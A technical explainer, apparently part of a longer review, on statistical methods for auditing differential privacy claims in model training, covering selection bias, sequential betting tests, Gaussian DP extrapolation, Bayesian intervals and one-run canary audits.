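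Dorseuil and colleagues attribute part of the 5% to 93% reductions to the valid methods being too conservative, and the rest to selection bias. In the simulation, none of these methods gave a bound above the true value in more than 0.42% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. They therefore expect that tighter valid methods exist. However, the comparison uses whichever valid method did best in each case. An auditor has to commit to one beforehand, so the reduction could be larger in practice. For Nasr and colleagues' audit at a proved epsilon of 4, the best method, DKW, gave 1.84, while K-fold would have given 1.43 and Bonferroni only 0.55.

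The paper's abstract also says that the re-analysed audits exceed the proved limits up to four times more often than their confidence level allows. That factor comes from the simulation. The true epsilon of the trained models is unknown, so nobody can say how often their uncorrected bounds were too high.

Correction left even less of the bound in Modi and colleagues' audits, which used 200 models per dataset. They report that Bonferroni correction often reduced their bounds to almost nothing, and that holding out models often made the bounds three to ten times looser. Their results for ordinary DP-SGD include 20 audits, covering four combinations of dataset and model at proved epsilons of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Without correction, 17 of the 20 had a Clopper-Pearson bound above zero. With half of the models held out to choose the threshold, only 4 did. For a digit classifier with a proved epsilon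 of 10, the bound fell from 1.07 to 0.18.

Their main results still use uncorrected bounds. This makes some sense because they propose a defence that makes canaries harder to detect, and an inflated bound makes the defence look worse than it is. The same reasoning doesn't justify uncorrected bounds for an auditor who accuses a developer of a violation, because inflation would then favour the auditor's claim.

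### Adding runs until a violation appears

An auditor with a properly fixed threshold can still invalidate the result by adding runs until the bound exceeds the claimed epsilon. This has the same problem as searching over thresholds, because the auditor calculates bounds at many sample sizes and reports the first one that is high enough.

Kutta and colleagues simulated a simple version of this practice. They drew numbers from a Gaussian with mean zero and, after each new number, used a standard test at the 5% level to check whether the mean was zero. In about 24% of 1,000 simulations, the test had wrongly rejected the true mean by the 200th number. This share approaches 100% as testing continues.

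Restarting an inconclusive audit from scratch still biases the result if only the successful audit is reported. Two separate audits, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one. An auditor who wants to check the results a few times can plan the checks in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction. With four checks, each gets an error probability of 1.25%, which lowers the ceiling of a large audit by about 0.32.

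### A bet against the privacy claim

A sequential test lets the auditor check the results after every run. The auditor bets against the privacy claim, on terms that cannot favour the auditor if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence that the claim is false.

Suppose a company claims ε = 1 with δ = 0. Before training each model, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include the canary, and the attack then guesses how the coin fell. If the claim is true, no attack can guess correctly with probability above e/(1 + e), or 73.1%. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.23 after every correct guess and by 0.37 after every wrong one. At a success rate of 73.1% the average multiplier is 1, and at any lower rate it is less than 1.

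The capital might still grow by luck, but it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, an auditor who stopped on reaching 20 would have an average capital above 1, which fair or unfavourable bets cannot produce. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the audit lasts. The auditor can therefore check the capital after each model, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and report a violation at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the capital has to reach 100.

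An attack that is right 90% of the time would raise the capital to 20 after about 35 models on average, and one that is always right would need 15. The auditor does not have to know the success rate beforehand, because the capital grows faster when the violation is larger. The size of the stake matters, though. With these multipliers, one wrong guess cancels almost five correct ones. If the auditor staked the whole capital every time, it would reach 20 after 10 correct guesses in a row, but a single error would reduce it to zero permanently.

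The auditor may change the threshold, the attack or the stake between models, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. The auditor uses each new score first to test the current threshold and then to help choose the next one. A sequential test can therefore avoid both the stopping bias and the threshold bias without a held-out set.

### The 2025 sequential test

González and colleagues turned this idea into a test for programs that the auditor can only run from outside. It does not need a ready-made attack. In each round the auditor draws one output X from one dataset and one output Y from its neighbour. A function f, learned from earlier rounds, gives each output a score between −1 and 1 and tries to score outputs of the first dataset higher. The capital is then multiplied by

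1 + λ × (f(X) − f(Y) − τ),

where λ is the stake, which the test also adjusts from past rounds. The threshold τ is the largest average difference in scores that the privacy claim permits:

τ = √2 × (1 − 2(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε)).

If the claim is true, the average of f(X) − f(Y) cannot exceed τ, so the bet does not favour the auditor.

Like an ordinary audit, the test assumes a fixed pair of neighbouring datasets and independent outputs. It also restricts f to a family of smooth functions built from a kernel, a measure of similarity between outputs. Under these conditions, the 5% error probability holds at any sample size.

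The benchmarks were small programs that publish an average with added noise. At a claimed epsilon of 0.01, the test detected three of four faulty programs in all 20 trials, after an average of 192 to 331 outputs per dataset. It detected the fourth in 85% of trials, after about 1,140 outputs. It never rejected either of the two correct programs. An earlier test with a fixed sample size missed two of the four faults even with 500,000 observations. Early stopping explains only part of this difference, because González and colleagues also proved a tighter link between the score difference and epsilon, which makes the test more sensitive.

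They also applied the test to DP-SGD, with access to the gradients during training, so each observation was a single training step rather than a trained model. On a version without privacy, the test rejected a per-step epsilon of 0.01 after 60 observations on average and 0.1 after 75. On a correct version, it found no violation in five runs of 500 observations. This shows only that the test did not refute the guarantee, although they take it as confirmation that the guarantee holds.

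The auditor obtains a lower bound by testing a series of candidate epsilons on the same outputs. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because rejecting any candidate above the true epsilon means also rejecting the smallest such candidate, which has a probability of at most 5%. The valid lower bound is the largest rejected candidate. González and colleagues instead report the smallest candidate that is not rejected, which can overstate the bound by up to one step of the series.

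The method is unsuited to the epsilons of most trained models. As ε grows, τ approaches √2 (about 1.414), the largest score difference any two distributions can have. τ is 1.280 at ε = 3 and 1.413 at ε = 8, where even an algorithm with no privacy would barely exceed it. The number of outputs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between τ and √2. For DP-SGD without privacy, the lower bound was 0.43 after 250 observations and 0.59 after 2,500.

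### The 2026 sequential test

Kutta and colleagues avoid this limit by using the attack's two error rates instead of a score difference. Their method, Advanced Privacy Testing, audits a claimed curve that gives the lowest permitted false negative rate for every false positive rate. The auditor builds an attack from a small initial sample, typically 50 outputs per dataset, then draws more outputs and compares the attack's observed error rates with the curve after every ten. The auditor declares a violation only if the observed rates fall below the curve by a margin that accounts for all comparisons, past and future.

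The margin comes from the theory of Brownian motion, a random path that sampling errors resemble more closely as data accumulate. The 5% error probability is therefore approximate, and the approximation improves with a larger initial sample. The main theorem also assumes independent outputs and a fixed attack. If the attack keeps changing, the guarantee needs further conditions, in particular that the changes shrink over time. The initial outputs are used both to build the attack and to estimate its error rates, so the result of an audit that stops very early calls for some caution. In simulations where the privacy claim was correct, at most 5% of audits raised a false alarm.

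On two of the same faulty programs, this test needed between 13% and 25% of the outputs that González and colleagues had reported:

| Claimed ε | Noise | 2025 test: average outputs per dataset | 2026 test: average outputs per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gaussian | 264 | 61 |
| 0.01 | Laplace | 331 | 81 |
| 0.1 | Gaussian | 562 | 72 |
| 0.1 | Laplace | 920 | 115 |

Kutta and colleagues do not claim that their 2026 test is always more efficient. When the distribution of outputs is unknown, the test estimates their probability densities, which works well for a single number but poorly for outputs with many dimensions, where the 2025 kernel test may do better. However, the 2026 test works over a wider range of claimed epsilons. Above roughly 0.43 with Gaussian noise and 0.34 with Laplace noise, the score difference of these two programs no longer exceeds τ, so the 2025 test cannot catch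 them reliably with any number of outputs. The 2026 test still detected violations above those values.

In theory, a sequential test needs at most a logarithmic factor more outputs to detect a small violation than a fixed-size test planned with perfect knowledge of that violation. If the privacy claim is true, the sequential test will usually not stop on its own, so the auditor still needs to set a maximum number of outputs.

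In a last experiment, Kutta and colleagues trained one image classifier with DP-SGD and 10,000 inserted canaries, and used the test to decide how many canary scores to examine. The proved guarantee was ε = 6.56 at δ = 10^(−5). They repeated the test on 250 random resamples of the scores. It never rejected the proved value. It rejected a claim of ε = 5.41 in about 35% of the resamples and a claim of ε = 4.88 in more than 99.5%, the latter after fewer than 3,000 scores on average. Stopping early saves canary scoring but not training, because the single training run must finish before the test begins. The method also treats the scores as independent. Kutta and colleagues made this more plausible by having each canary affect a different coordinate of the gradient, but they do not claim that the test remains valid under arbitrary dependence between canaries.

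## Assumptions that allow fewer repetitions

Early stopping saves many runs only when the violation is large. An auditor who still cannot complete enough runs can make assumptions that reduce the number needed. The auditor can assume a shape for the algorithm's noise and use it to infer how often rare errors occur from how often common ones do, or start from a prior distribution for the attack's error rates. Both methods usually give a higher bound from the same counts, but the bound is reliable only if the assumption is.

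### Inferring rare errors from common ones

For two neighbouring datasets, the trade-off curve gives the lowest FNR that any attack can reach at each FPR. If the output reveals nothing, the curve is the straight line FNR = 1 − FPR, and it sinks towards zero as the output reveals more. An (ε, δ) guarantee means only that the curve never falls below two straight lines. With Gaussian noise, the curve touches those lines only where one of the two error rates is very low, so an attack with ordinary error rates makes the algorithm look more private than it is. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, an algorithm with Gaussian noise has ε = 1 at δ = 10^(−5). At an FPR of 23%, even the best possible attack gives a direct bound of only 0.3, however many runs the auditor makes.

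Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) replaces the two lines with a curve. An algorithm satisfies μ-GDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack,

FNR ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The right-hand side is the lowest FNR possible when the attacker has to tell a Gaussian with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. An auditor who assumes that the algorithm's own curve has this shape needs only one point on it to know the rest. The calculation goes as follows.

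1. The auditor computes the usual Clopper-Pearson upper bounds on both error rates, FPR_U and FNR_U = 1 − TPR_L.
2. The lower bound on μ is Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_U) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_U), or zero if this is negative.
3. The auditor converts μ to epsilon by solving this equation for ε at the chosen δ:

   δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

If an attack makes no errors in 100 runs on each dataset, both error rates could still be as high as 3.62% at 95% confidence. The direct lower bound on epsilon is then ln(0.9638/0.0362), or 3.28. The Gaussian method uses the same two limits to show that μ is at least 2Φ⁻¹(0.9638), or 3.59, which converts to an epsilon of 21.1 at δ = 10^(−5).

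The runs contain no evidence about the events that make epsilon 21.1 instead of 3.28. On the Gaussian curve with μ = 3.59, an attack demonstrates an epsilon of 21.1 only at a threshold so strict that the TPR is about 0.002% and the FPR about 8 × 10^(−15). At that FPR, the attack would produce one false positive in roughly 120 trillion runs without the canary, and the auditor has made 100.

Now suppose a different program outputs only "present" or "absent" and is right 96.38% of the time. Its error rates equal the two limits above, so the audit cannot rule it out, but its true epsilon is 3.28 with δ = 0. A formula in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that this program also satisfies GDP with μ = 3.59. The audit cannot distinguish it from a Gaussian program with an epsilon of 21.1.

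The assumption matters just as much for attacks that make errors. For a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2%, the two routes give these bounds at 95% confidence:

| Runs per dataset | Direct bound on ε | Lower bound on μ | ε from μ, at δ = 10^(−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.83 | 1.72 | 8.3 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 1.80 | 8.8 |

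With unlimited runs, the direct bound at this threshold would be 3.00 and the Gaussian bound would be 8.8. Neither would have any sampling error, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed curve.

### Testing a claim about the curve

Steps 1 and 2 do not need the assumption, which enters only in step 3. The definition of GDP covers every attack, so the lower bound on μ is valid for any algorithm, whatever the shape of its curve. If the bound exceeds a claimed μ, the claim is false at the stated confidence level. Dorseuil and colleagues define a violation the same way.

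Suppose developers claim 0.5-GDP, which corresponds to ε = 2.0 at δ = 10^(−5), and an auditor counts 40 true positives and 2 false positives in 100 runs per dataset. The lower bound on μ is 0.96, so the auditor refutes the GDP claim without assuming anything about the code. If the developers had claimed only the pair ε = 2.0 and δ = 10^(−5), the direct lower bound on ε of 1.46 would not refute it. The auditor could then report a violation only by assuming that the noise is Gaussian.

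It is therefore worth asking developers for the whole curve behind their epsilon, which privacy accountants for DP-SGD can compute. An auditor can compare the attack's error rates with this curve directly. Fewer runs can refute the curve because it is a stronger claim than a single (epsilon, delta) pair.

### Two training runs instead of thousands

Nasr and colleagues introduced GDP-based auditing in 2023 and combined it with a second way to reduce the number of training runs. DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, so an auditor who can observe the steps can treat each one as a trial. The audit then needs only two training runs, one with the canary and one without, instead of thousands of trained models.

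The canary is a gradient, a list of numbers with one entry per model parameter, in which every entry is zero except one that equals the clipping norm. At each step the trainer computes two noisy sums of clipped gradients from separately drawn batches and adds the canary to one. The score is the dot product of the noisy sum with the canary. Ordinary gradients contribute almost nothing to the score because they are close to zero at the canary's nonzero entry. After rescaling, the scores follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a mean of 0 without the canary or 1 with it. Distinguishing these two distributions is the problem used to define GDP, with μ = 1/σ.

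The auditor still has to convert this lower bound for one step into one for the whole training run. For Gaussian steps the squares of μ add up, so the μ of T equal steps is √T times the μ of one step. DP-SGD also draws its batches at random, which makes each step's trade-off curve non-Gaussian. In that case, Nasr and colleagues use a numerical accountant to compute the epsilon of the full run from the noise level implied by the audit.

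A long training run can still give an imprecise audit. Suppose every step uses all the data, the run has 2,500 steps, and the total μ is 2. The μ of one step is then 0.04. With 2,500 scores on each side, the best attack has error rates of about 49%, and their upper confidence bounds are about 51%, so the lower bound on μ will usually be zero. Doubling the number of steps with the total μ still at 2 would not help, because the μ of one step would shrink by the same factor as the sampling error.

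Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem because their batches were small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, the batches for their larger network held 4,096 images on average, or about 8% of the data. Small random batches let DP-SGD reach the same epsilon with less noise relative to one record's gradient. In most experiments, they put the canary in every batch, so each step revealed much more about it than ordinary training would. They then used the accountant to allow for random batches, assuming that the code draws them correctly. They acknowledge that this audit would probably miss a bug in the batch sampling.

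On that network, with δ = 10^(−5), the methods gave these lower bounds at a nominal 95% level:

| Proved ε | Direct, Clopper-Pearson | Direct, log-Katz | Known curve, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 4.17 | 5.80 |

Threshold selection biased all of these bounds upwards, but the comparison is still informative because the auditors chose thresholds the same way for every method. The bounds from the known curve were similar on shopping records and on images made of random pixels. Earlier audits that inserted gradients had found epsilons below 1 on CIFAR-10 when the proved value was 8.

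The method requires the auditor to see every noisy gradient and insert a gradient of their own choosing. Developers testing their own code can easily get this access, and the privacy proof of DP-SGD allows for an attacker who has it. A weaker auditor, who sees each step but can insert only an input such as an image, still came close to the proved epsilon in some settings, for epsilon values below 10. To get this result, Nasr and colleagues designed an image whose gradient overlaps as little as possible with the others, and used only the first 250 steps, which leaked more than later ones.

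An auditor who sees only the finished model is again limited to one score per model, and so loses the main way to reduce the number of training runs. In this setting, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. When the proved epsilon was 8, their best lower bound was about 1.6 on CIFAR-10, and they detected no leakage on the random images.

### Bugs that the direct bound missed

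Nasr and colleagues also planted three bugs in DP-SGD, each time claiming an epsilon of 1.27, and audited single steps.

In the first, the code clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient, so one record could have almost unlimited influence. Every method detected a violation. But the direct bounds stayed below 10, which could have led readers to think that some privacy remained, while the Gaussian method gave a bound above 35.

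The second bug limited the random number generator to 100 possible seeds, and so to 100 noise vectors. A similar mistake had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, a machine learning library, where the code reused a random seed for different parts of the model. The Gaussian route and the log-Katz interval detected the planted bug, but the direct Clopper-Pearson bound did not. Noise that takes only 100 values is not Gaussian, so the auditor should not report the epsilon from the Gaussian route as a measurement. The finding of a violation still holds, because the claim under test also assumed Gaussian noise.

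The third bug was the reduced noise that direct audits missed even at a correct epsilon of 2.17. The Gaussian method detected it at 1.57. This is probably the most useful result for developers, because they can easily miscalibrate noise slightly without noticing.

### When the curve is not Gaussian

Modi and colleagues call the conversion from μ to epsilon a heuristic unless the algorithm's true curve is Gaussian. They prove with two examples that the curve for DP-SGD need not be Gaussian.

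The first example uses random batches. A dataset contains a single number, either 0 or 1. The algorithm includes it in the batch with probability one half, then publishes the batch's sum plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the number is 0, the output follows a Gaussian with mean 0. If it is 1, the output follows an equal mixture of two Gaussians, with means 0 and 1. Even a very low output is at most twice as likely under 0 as under 1, because the 1 is left out of the batch half of the time. With two Gaussians that differ only in their means, a low enough output can be arbitrarily strong evidence for the lower mean. No value of μ therefore reproduces the mixture's curve.

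In the second example, the algorithm releases only its final result. It first draws a secret random number, independent of the data. If the number is positive, the algorithm publishes the data value plus Gaussian noise, and otherwise it publishes only the noise. Both stages are Gaussian, and an attacker who saw the secret number would either face an ordinary Gaussian problem or know that the output was only noise. An attacker who sees only the final output faces the same mixture as before. An auditor of a finished model is in this position, because nobody publishes the intermediate models.

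These examples prove that the assumption can be false, but not that the resulting bound is too high. For the mixture, the true epsilon at δ = 10^(−5) is 3.53. With exact error rates, the Gaussian route gives 1.7 at an FPR of 50% and 2.7 at an FPR of 2.3%. It exceeds 3.53 only at FPRs below about one in a million, which no audit with a few thousand runs can measure. At the FPRs such an audit can measure, the Gaussian route therefore underestimates epsilon in this case. Nasr and colleagues likewise report that approximating random batches with a Gaussian curve gives conservative estimates in practice.

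For other algorithms, the Gaussian route can give an epsilon that is too high. Laplace noise is the standard choice for guarantees with δ = 0. Suppose a correct program publishes a count plus Laplace noise with scale 1, which gives an epsilon of exactly 1. An attack with its threshold halfway between the two possible counts has error rates of 30.3%. With 30 errors in 100 runs on each dataset, the Gaussian route gives an epsilon of 2.0 at δ = 10^(−5), and with unlimited runs it gives 4.5. An auditor who used this route without checking the type of noise would wrongly report a violation, and more runs would make the evidence for it look stronger.

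Results for models trained with clipping but no noise are harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues audited such models with 1,000 runs per dataset and reported lower bounds between 23.4 and 41.0. Their method could return at most 44.0, and the direct bound could not have exceeded 5.60. The attack clearly separated the models trained with the canary from the others, so the conclusion that clipping alone provides no privacy seems sound. The size of the reported bounds is less well supported. Training added no Gaussian noise, so nothing in the algorithm's design justifies extrapolating to 41.

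### The central limit defence

The usual argument for the Gaussian assumption is a central limit theorem for privacy. Just as the sum of many small random effects approaches a normal distribution, the combined trade-off curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one. DP-SGD takes thousands of steps, so its curve should be close to Gaussian.

Gomez and colleagues checked this with numerical accountants. For one published image classifier, trained for 2,000 steps with about a third of the data in each batch, the curve for μ = 1.57 matched the accountant's curve almost perfectly. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if the noise is at least twice the clipping norm and training lasts at least 400 steps, describing the algorithm by μ overstates the largest possible gap between an attack's TPR and FPR by at most two percentage points.

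This is strong evidence, but an auditor should not rely on it too heavily. A discrepancy of one or two percentage points is at least a thousand times larger than a δ of 10^(−5), so agreement within that margin is not enough on its own to validate an epsilon at such a δ. Gomez and colleagues also compared the curves on logarithmic scales, which show the rare events, and found close agreement in the cases they plotted. The formula from the limit theorem can underestimate the privacy loss over a finite number of steps, so they and Nasr and colleagues use privacy accountants instead.

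The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the output of every step. Modi and colleagues point out that it therefore does not justify the Gaussian route when the attacker sees only the final model, which is the setting where their second example applies. Finally, privacy accountants and limit theorems describe the algorithm as designed, but a bug in the code can change the shape of the noise as well as its size.

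Some algorithms avoid these problems because they are Gaussian by construction. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) audited two popular generators of synthetic tables. They restricted both to publishing counts for single columns, so all the noise was Gaussian and the design implied μ = 0.45. Earlier audits at an epsilon of 1 had given a lower bound of zero. Theirs, with 5,000 models per dataset, gave 0.43. They used 4,000 of the 10,000 outputs to train the attack, 2,000 to choose the threshold, and 4,000 to compute the bound.

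An auditor can also assume that the algorithm is known but its noise level is not, without requiring its curve to be Gaussian. Koskela and Mohammadi (2024), in *Black Box Differential Privacy Auditing Using Total Variation Distance*, estimate the total variation distance between the scores of training records and held-out records. This distance is the largest gap between TPR and FPR that any attack on the scores could achieve, and it depends mostly on common outcomes. Given the details of the training algorithm, they find the noise level that would produce that distance and use that noise level to calculate epsilon at any δ. For Gaussian noise, a distance of 38% corresponds to μ = 1 and an epsilon of 4.4 at δ = 10^(−5). If the description of the algorithm is wrong, the conversion fails in the same way as the Gaussian route.

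### A prior on the error rates

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* makes an assumption about the attack's error rates rather than the algorithm's curve. It treats the FPR and FNR as random quantities and gives each the prior distribution Beta(1/2, 1/2), known as the Jeffreys prior. Statisticians regard this prior as uninformative, although it gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1. It assigns a probability of 6.4% to an FPR below 1%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior.

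After x errors in n runs, the distribution for that error rate becomes Beta(1/2 + x, 1/2 + n − x). The distributions for the two error rates together determine a distribution for the attack's epsilon. The probability that epsilon is at most some value is the probability that this value permits the pair of error rates. The paper computes this probability by numerical integration. An auditor can get the same answer by drawing many pairs of rates from the two Beta distributions, calculating epsilon for each pair with the usual formulas, and sorting the results. The middle 95% form a 95% credible interval, and its lower end serves as the lower bound on epsilon.

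The intervals are narrower mainly because this method bounds both rates together instead of each one separately. In experiments with 1,000 scores, the paper's 90% intervals were 34% to 40% narrower than those from Clopper-Pearson. For a text classifier trained without privacy, the interval shrank from 0.60–3.3 to 1.08–2.7. Applying the Jeffreys prior to each rate separately narrowed the intervals by only 4% to 16%.

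In a simulation with an attack that guesses correctly 60% of the time, estimating epsilon to within 0.15 took about 1,500 scores with Clopper-Pearson limits and just over 500 with the Bayesian method.

### Credible and confident

A 95% credible interval contains the attack's epsilon with probability 95%, given the observed counts and the prior. Over repeated audits, it is right 95% of the time on average across error rates drawn from the prior, but for a particular algorithm it may be wrong much more than 5% of the time. A 95% confidence bound, by contrast, must be right in at least 95% of repeated audits for every algorithm.

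If an attack makes no errors in 100 runs per dataset, the lower end of the 95% credible interval for epsilon is about 4.6, but no method that is valid at 95% confidence can report more than 4.19. Suppose the algorithm under test outputs only "present" or "absent" and has a true epsilon of 4.5. Its output is correct 98.9% of the time, so all 200 answers are correct in 11% of audits, and in each of those the credible bound is too high. A reader who took the credible interval for a confidence interval with 2.5% on each side would expect this error in at most 2.5% of audits.

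The prior causes some of this excess. With a uniform prior, the same perfect result gives a lower end of about 4.0. Two auditors with identical data could thus report lower ends that differ by 0.6 merely because they chose different priors, both easy to defend.

Nasr and colleagues caution that comparing Bayesian and Clopper-Pearson bounds may be slightly unfair, because they express different kinds of uncertainty, and that it is unclear how approximating the integral numerically affects the bound's soundness. Even so, they combined the Bayesian method with the known curve, which raised their bound for a proved epsilon of 8 from 5.80 to 7.09. Ganev and colleagues used the same combination and state that their bound of 0.43 may not have valid confidence coverage. With about 2,000 test outputs per dataset, even the best possible attack on μ = 0.45 would typically give a Clopper-Pearson bound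 of only 0.34 at 95% confidence. Their audit still detected leakage that earlier audits had missed, but its bound is close to the design value partly because of the choice of interval.

### How much each bound depends on its assumption

The table compares the methods at δ = 10^(−5). The Bayesian figures are the lower ends of 95% credible intervals, and the others are 95% confidence bounds. The second and third columns are for an attack with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2%.

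| Method | 100 runs per dataset | 10,000 runs | 100 runs, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Clopper-Pearson | 1.46 | 2.83 | 3.28 |
| Direct, Bayesian | 1.8 | 2.86 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian curve, Clopper-Pearson | 4.2 | 8.3 | 21.1 |

The prior matters less as the error counts grow. With 10,000 runs and 200 false positives, the Bayesian and Clopper-Pearson bounds are almost equal, so a poor prior would hardly affect the result. The prior still matters for an attack that makes no errors, because its error counts stay at zero however many runs the auditor makes.

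The effect of the Gaussian assumption does not shrink in this way. The gap between the Gaussian and direct bounds grows from 2.7 at 100 runs to 5.5 at 10,000. With more runs, the auditor measures one point on the curve more precisely but still extrapolates from it to events that never occurred in the audit.

An auditor can partly check the shape by calculating μ at several thresholds, since it should be the same at all of them if the curve is Gaussian. For the mixture of Modi and colleagues, μ is 0.44 at an FPR of 50% and 0.66 at an FPR of 2.3%. With 100 runs per dataset, sampling error hides this difference. Detecting it reliably takes a few thousand, which is most of the runs that the assumption was supposed to save, and the check still covers only common errors. For rare errors, the auditor has to rely on what is known about the code, such as which noise generator it calls and whether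 anything other than Gaussian noise separates the data from the output.

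## Testing many records in one training run

Training a new model for every observation takes too much compute when the models are large, whatever the auditor assumes about the noise. The auditor can instead get many observations from the same model. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski gave a valid way to do this for almost any private algorithm.

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data and tails leaves it out. All the ordinary training records stay in.
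2. The auditor trains the model once.
3. Each canary gets a score. An auditor who has only the finished model can use the drop in the model's loss on the canary during training. An auditor who can watch the training takes the dot product of each update with the canary's clipped gradient and adds up the results.
4. The auditor guesses "present" for the canaries with the highest scores and "absent" for those with the lowest, and may abstain on the rest.
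5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coins and counts r guesses, of which v are correct.

With 1,000 canaries, about 500 end up in the training data. If the auditor compared a model trained on this data with one trained on no canaries, the general rule for groups of records would multiply epsilon by about 500. The auditor avoids this by flipping a separate coin to decide whether to include each canary, then guessing the results, because each guess concerns the presence of only one record.

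### From correct guesses to a bound

If δ = 0 and the algorithm satisfies a given ε, no guess can be right with probability above e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At an error probability of β, the lower bound is the largest ε for which

Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v] ≤ β.

For every ε up to this bound, v or more correct guesses would be too unlikely to attribute to chance. Keinan and colleagues write the same bound using a Clopper-Pearson limit. The auditor finds the one-sided lower limit p on the success rate and reports ln(p / (1 − p)), or zero if this is negative.

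If 100 guesses out of 100 are correct, then p^100 = 0.05, so p is 97.05% and the bound is ln(0.9705 / 0.0295), or 3.49. Other results at 95% confidence are:

| Share of guesses correct | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses | 10,000 guesses | Unlimited guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 3.49 | 5.81 | 8.11 | no limit |

The repetition ceiling therefore still exists, but it now depends on the number of guesses. To demonstrate an epsilon of 8, the auditor needs at least 8,932 guesses, all of them correct. Guesses take far fewer resources than training runs, so an auditor can often make that many, but getting them right is harder. An attack that is right 75% of the time can never demonstrate an epsilon above 1.10, and with 100 guesses, at least 59 must be correct to demonstrate an epsilon above zero.

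### Why the scores need not be independent

Although scores from the same model are correlated, the one-run bound is binomial, because it relies on the coins and not on the scores.

The proof for δ = 0 bounds the probability that each guess is right, given the trained model. Before training, the first canary is equally likely to be present or absent. The datasets with and without it are neighbours, so the model is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other, and seeing the model can shift the odds that the canary is present by at most that factor. The first guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

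Suppose we know whether the first canary was present. The second coin was independent of the first, so its odds were also even before training, and the model can shift them by at most a factor of e^ε. The same limit applies to every other canary, whatever the earlier answers were. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach a given total than the number of heads in r independent tosses of a coin with that bias.

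This argument holds regardless of how the scores relate to each other. Suppose the training noise pushes all the scores up together, and an auditor with a fixed threshold guesses "present" for every canary. About half of the guesses will be right, and the bound will usually be zero.

However, the coins must be fair and independent. If a script tosses one coin for each block of ten canaries, 100 guesses cover only ten independent tosses, and the bound can be far too high. The guesses must also depend on the coins only through the model, so an auditor cannot choose the number of guesses after seeing which ones were right.

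### The cost of delta

When δ is above zero, a few outputs may reveal more than ε allows, and the bound needs a correction. Let f(v) be the binomial probability of at least v correct guesses, and let m count all the canaries, including those on which the auditor abstains. The probability of at least v correct guesses is then at most

f(v) + 2mδ × the maximum over i of (f(v − i) − f(v)) / i,

where i runs from 1 to m. The lower bound is the largest ε for which this total stays within β.

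The correction grows with the number of canaries, m, so adding canaries can weaken the bound even if the auditor makes no guesses about them. The proof has to allow for an algorithm that leaks little in most runs but uses the δ allowance of all its canaries in the remaining few. With 100,000 canaries, 1,500 guesses and β = 5%, such an algorithm can concentrate δ by a factor of more than 1,300. Real training algorithms probably do not work this way, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* offers no general way to rule it out.

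The paper illustrates the effect with a simple program. For each of 100,000 canaries, it publishes +1 or −1, depending on the coin, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. Its epsilon is 4.38 at δ = 10^(−5). The best lower bound, 2.675, came from 1,510 guesses. Applying the same formula to other numbers of guesses gives:

| Guesses | Expected share correct | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
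| 100 | 98% | 0.7 |
| 1,510 | 95.3% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 69% | 0.8 |

With 100 guesses, the bound is weak mainly because of the correction for delta, without which 98 correct guesses would give a bound of 2.7. With 100,000, it is weak because too many of the guesses are little better than coin tosses. Even at the best setting, sampling error and delta explain only about 0.33 of the gap of 1.7. The rest arises because an epsilon of 4.38 would permit a success rate of 98.8%, and with Gaussian noise only very rare scores allow guesses that certain.

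### Results on an image classifier

The paper's main experiment trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. The canaries were artificial gradients of the kind Nasr and colleagues used, each with its own coordinate, and the auditor saw every training step. For proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. All four bounds are somewhat too high, because the team picked the number of guesses after seeing the results. At an epsilon of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%, so a developer could perhaps audit the same model it plans to release.

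Audits that used real images and only the finished model were much weaker. Beyond a certain number, extra canaries made the bound worse, possibly because the model could not memorise them all. Adding ordinary training data also weakened the audit considerably.

The same guesses can give a higher bound if the auditor tests a whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. In the test of Mahloujifar and colleagues, the auditor assumes that the probability of getting at least the observed number of correct guesses was above 5%. The auditor then uses the curve to calculate how probable slightly lower counts must have been, working down one count at a time. If the probabilities add up to more than 1, the assumption was false, and the auditor rejects the claimed curve.

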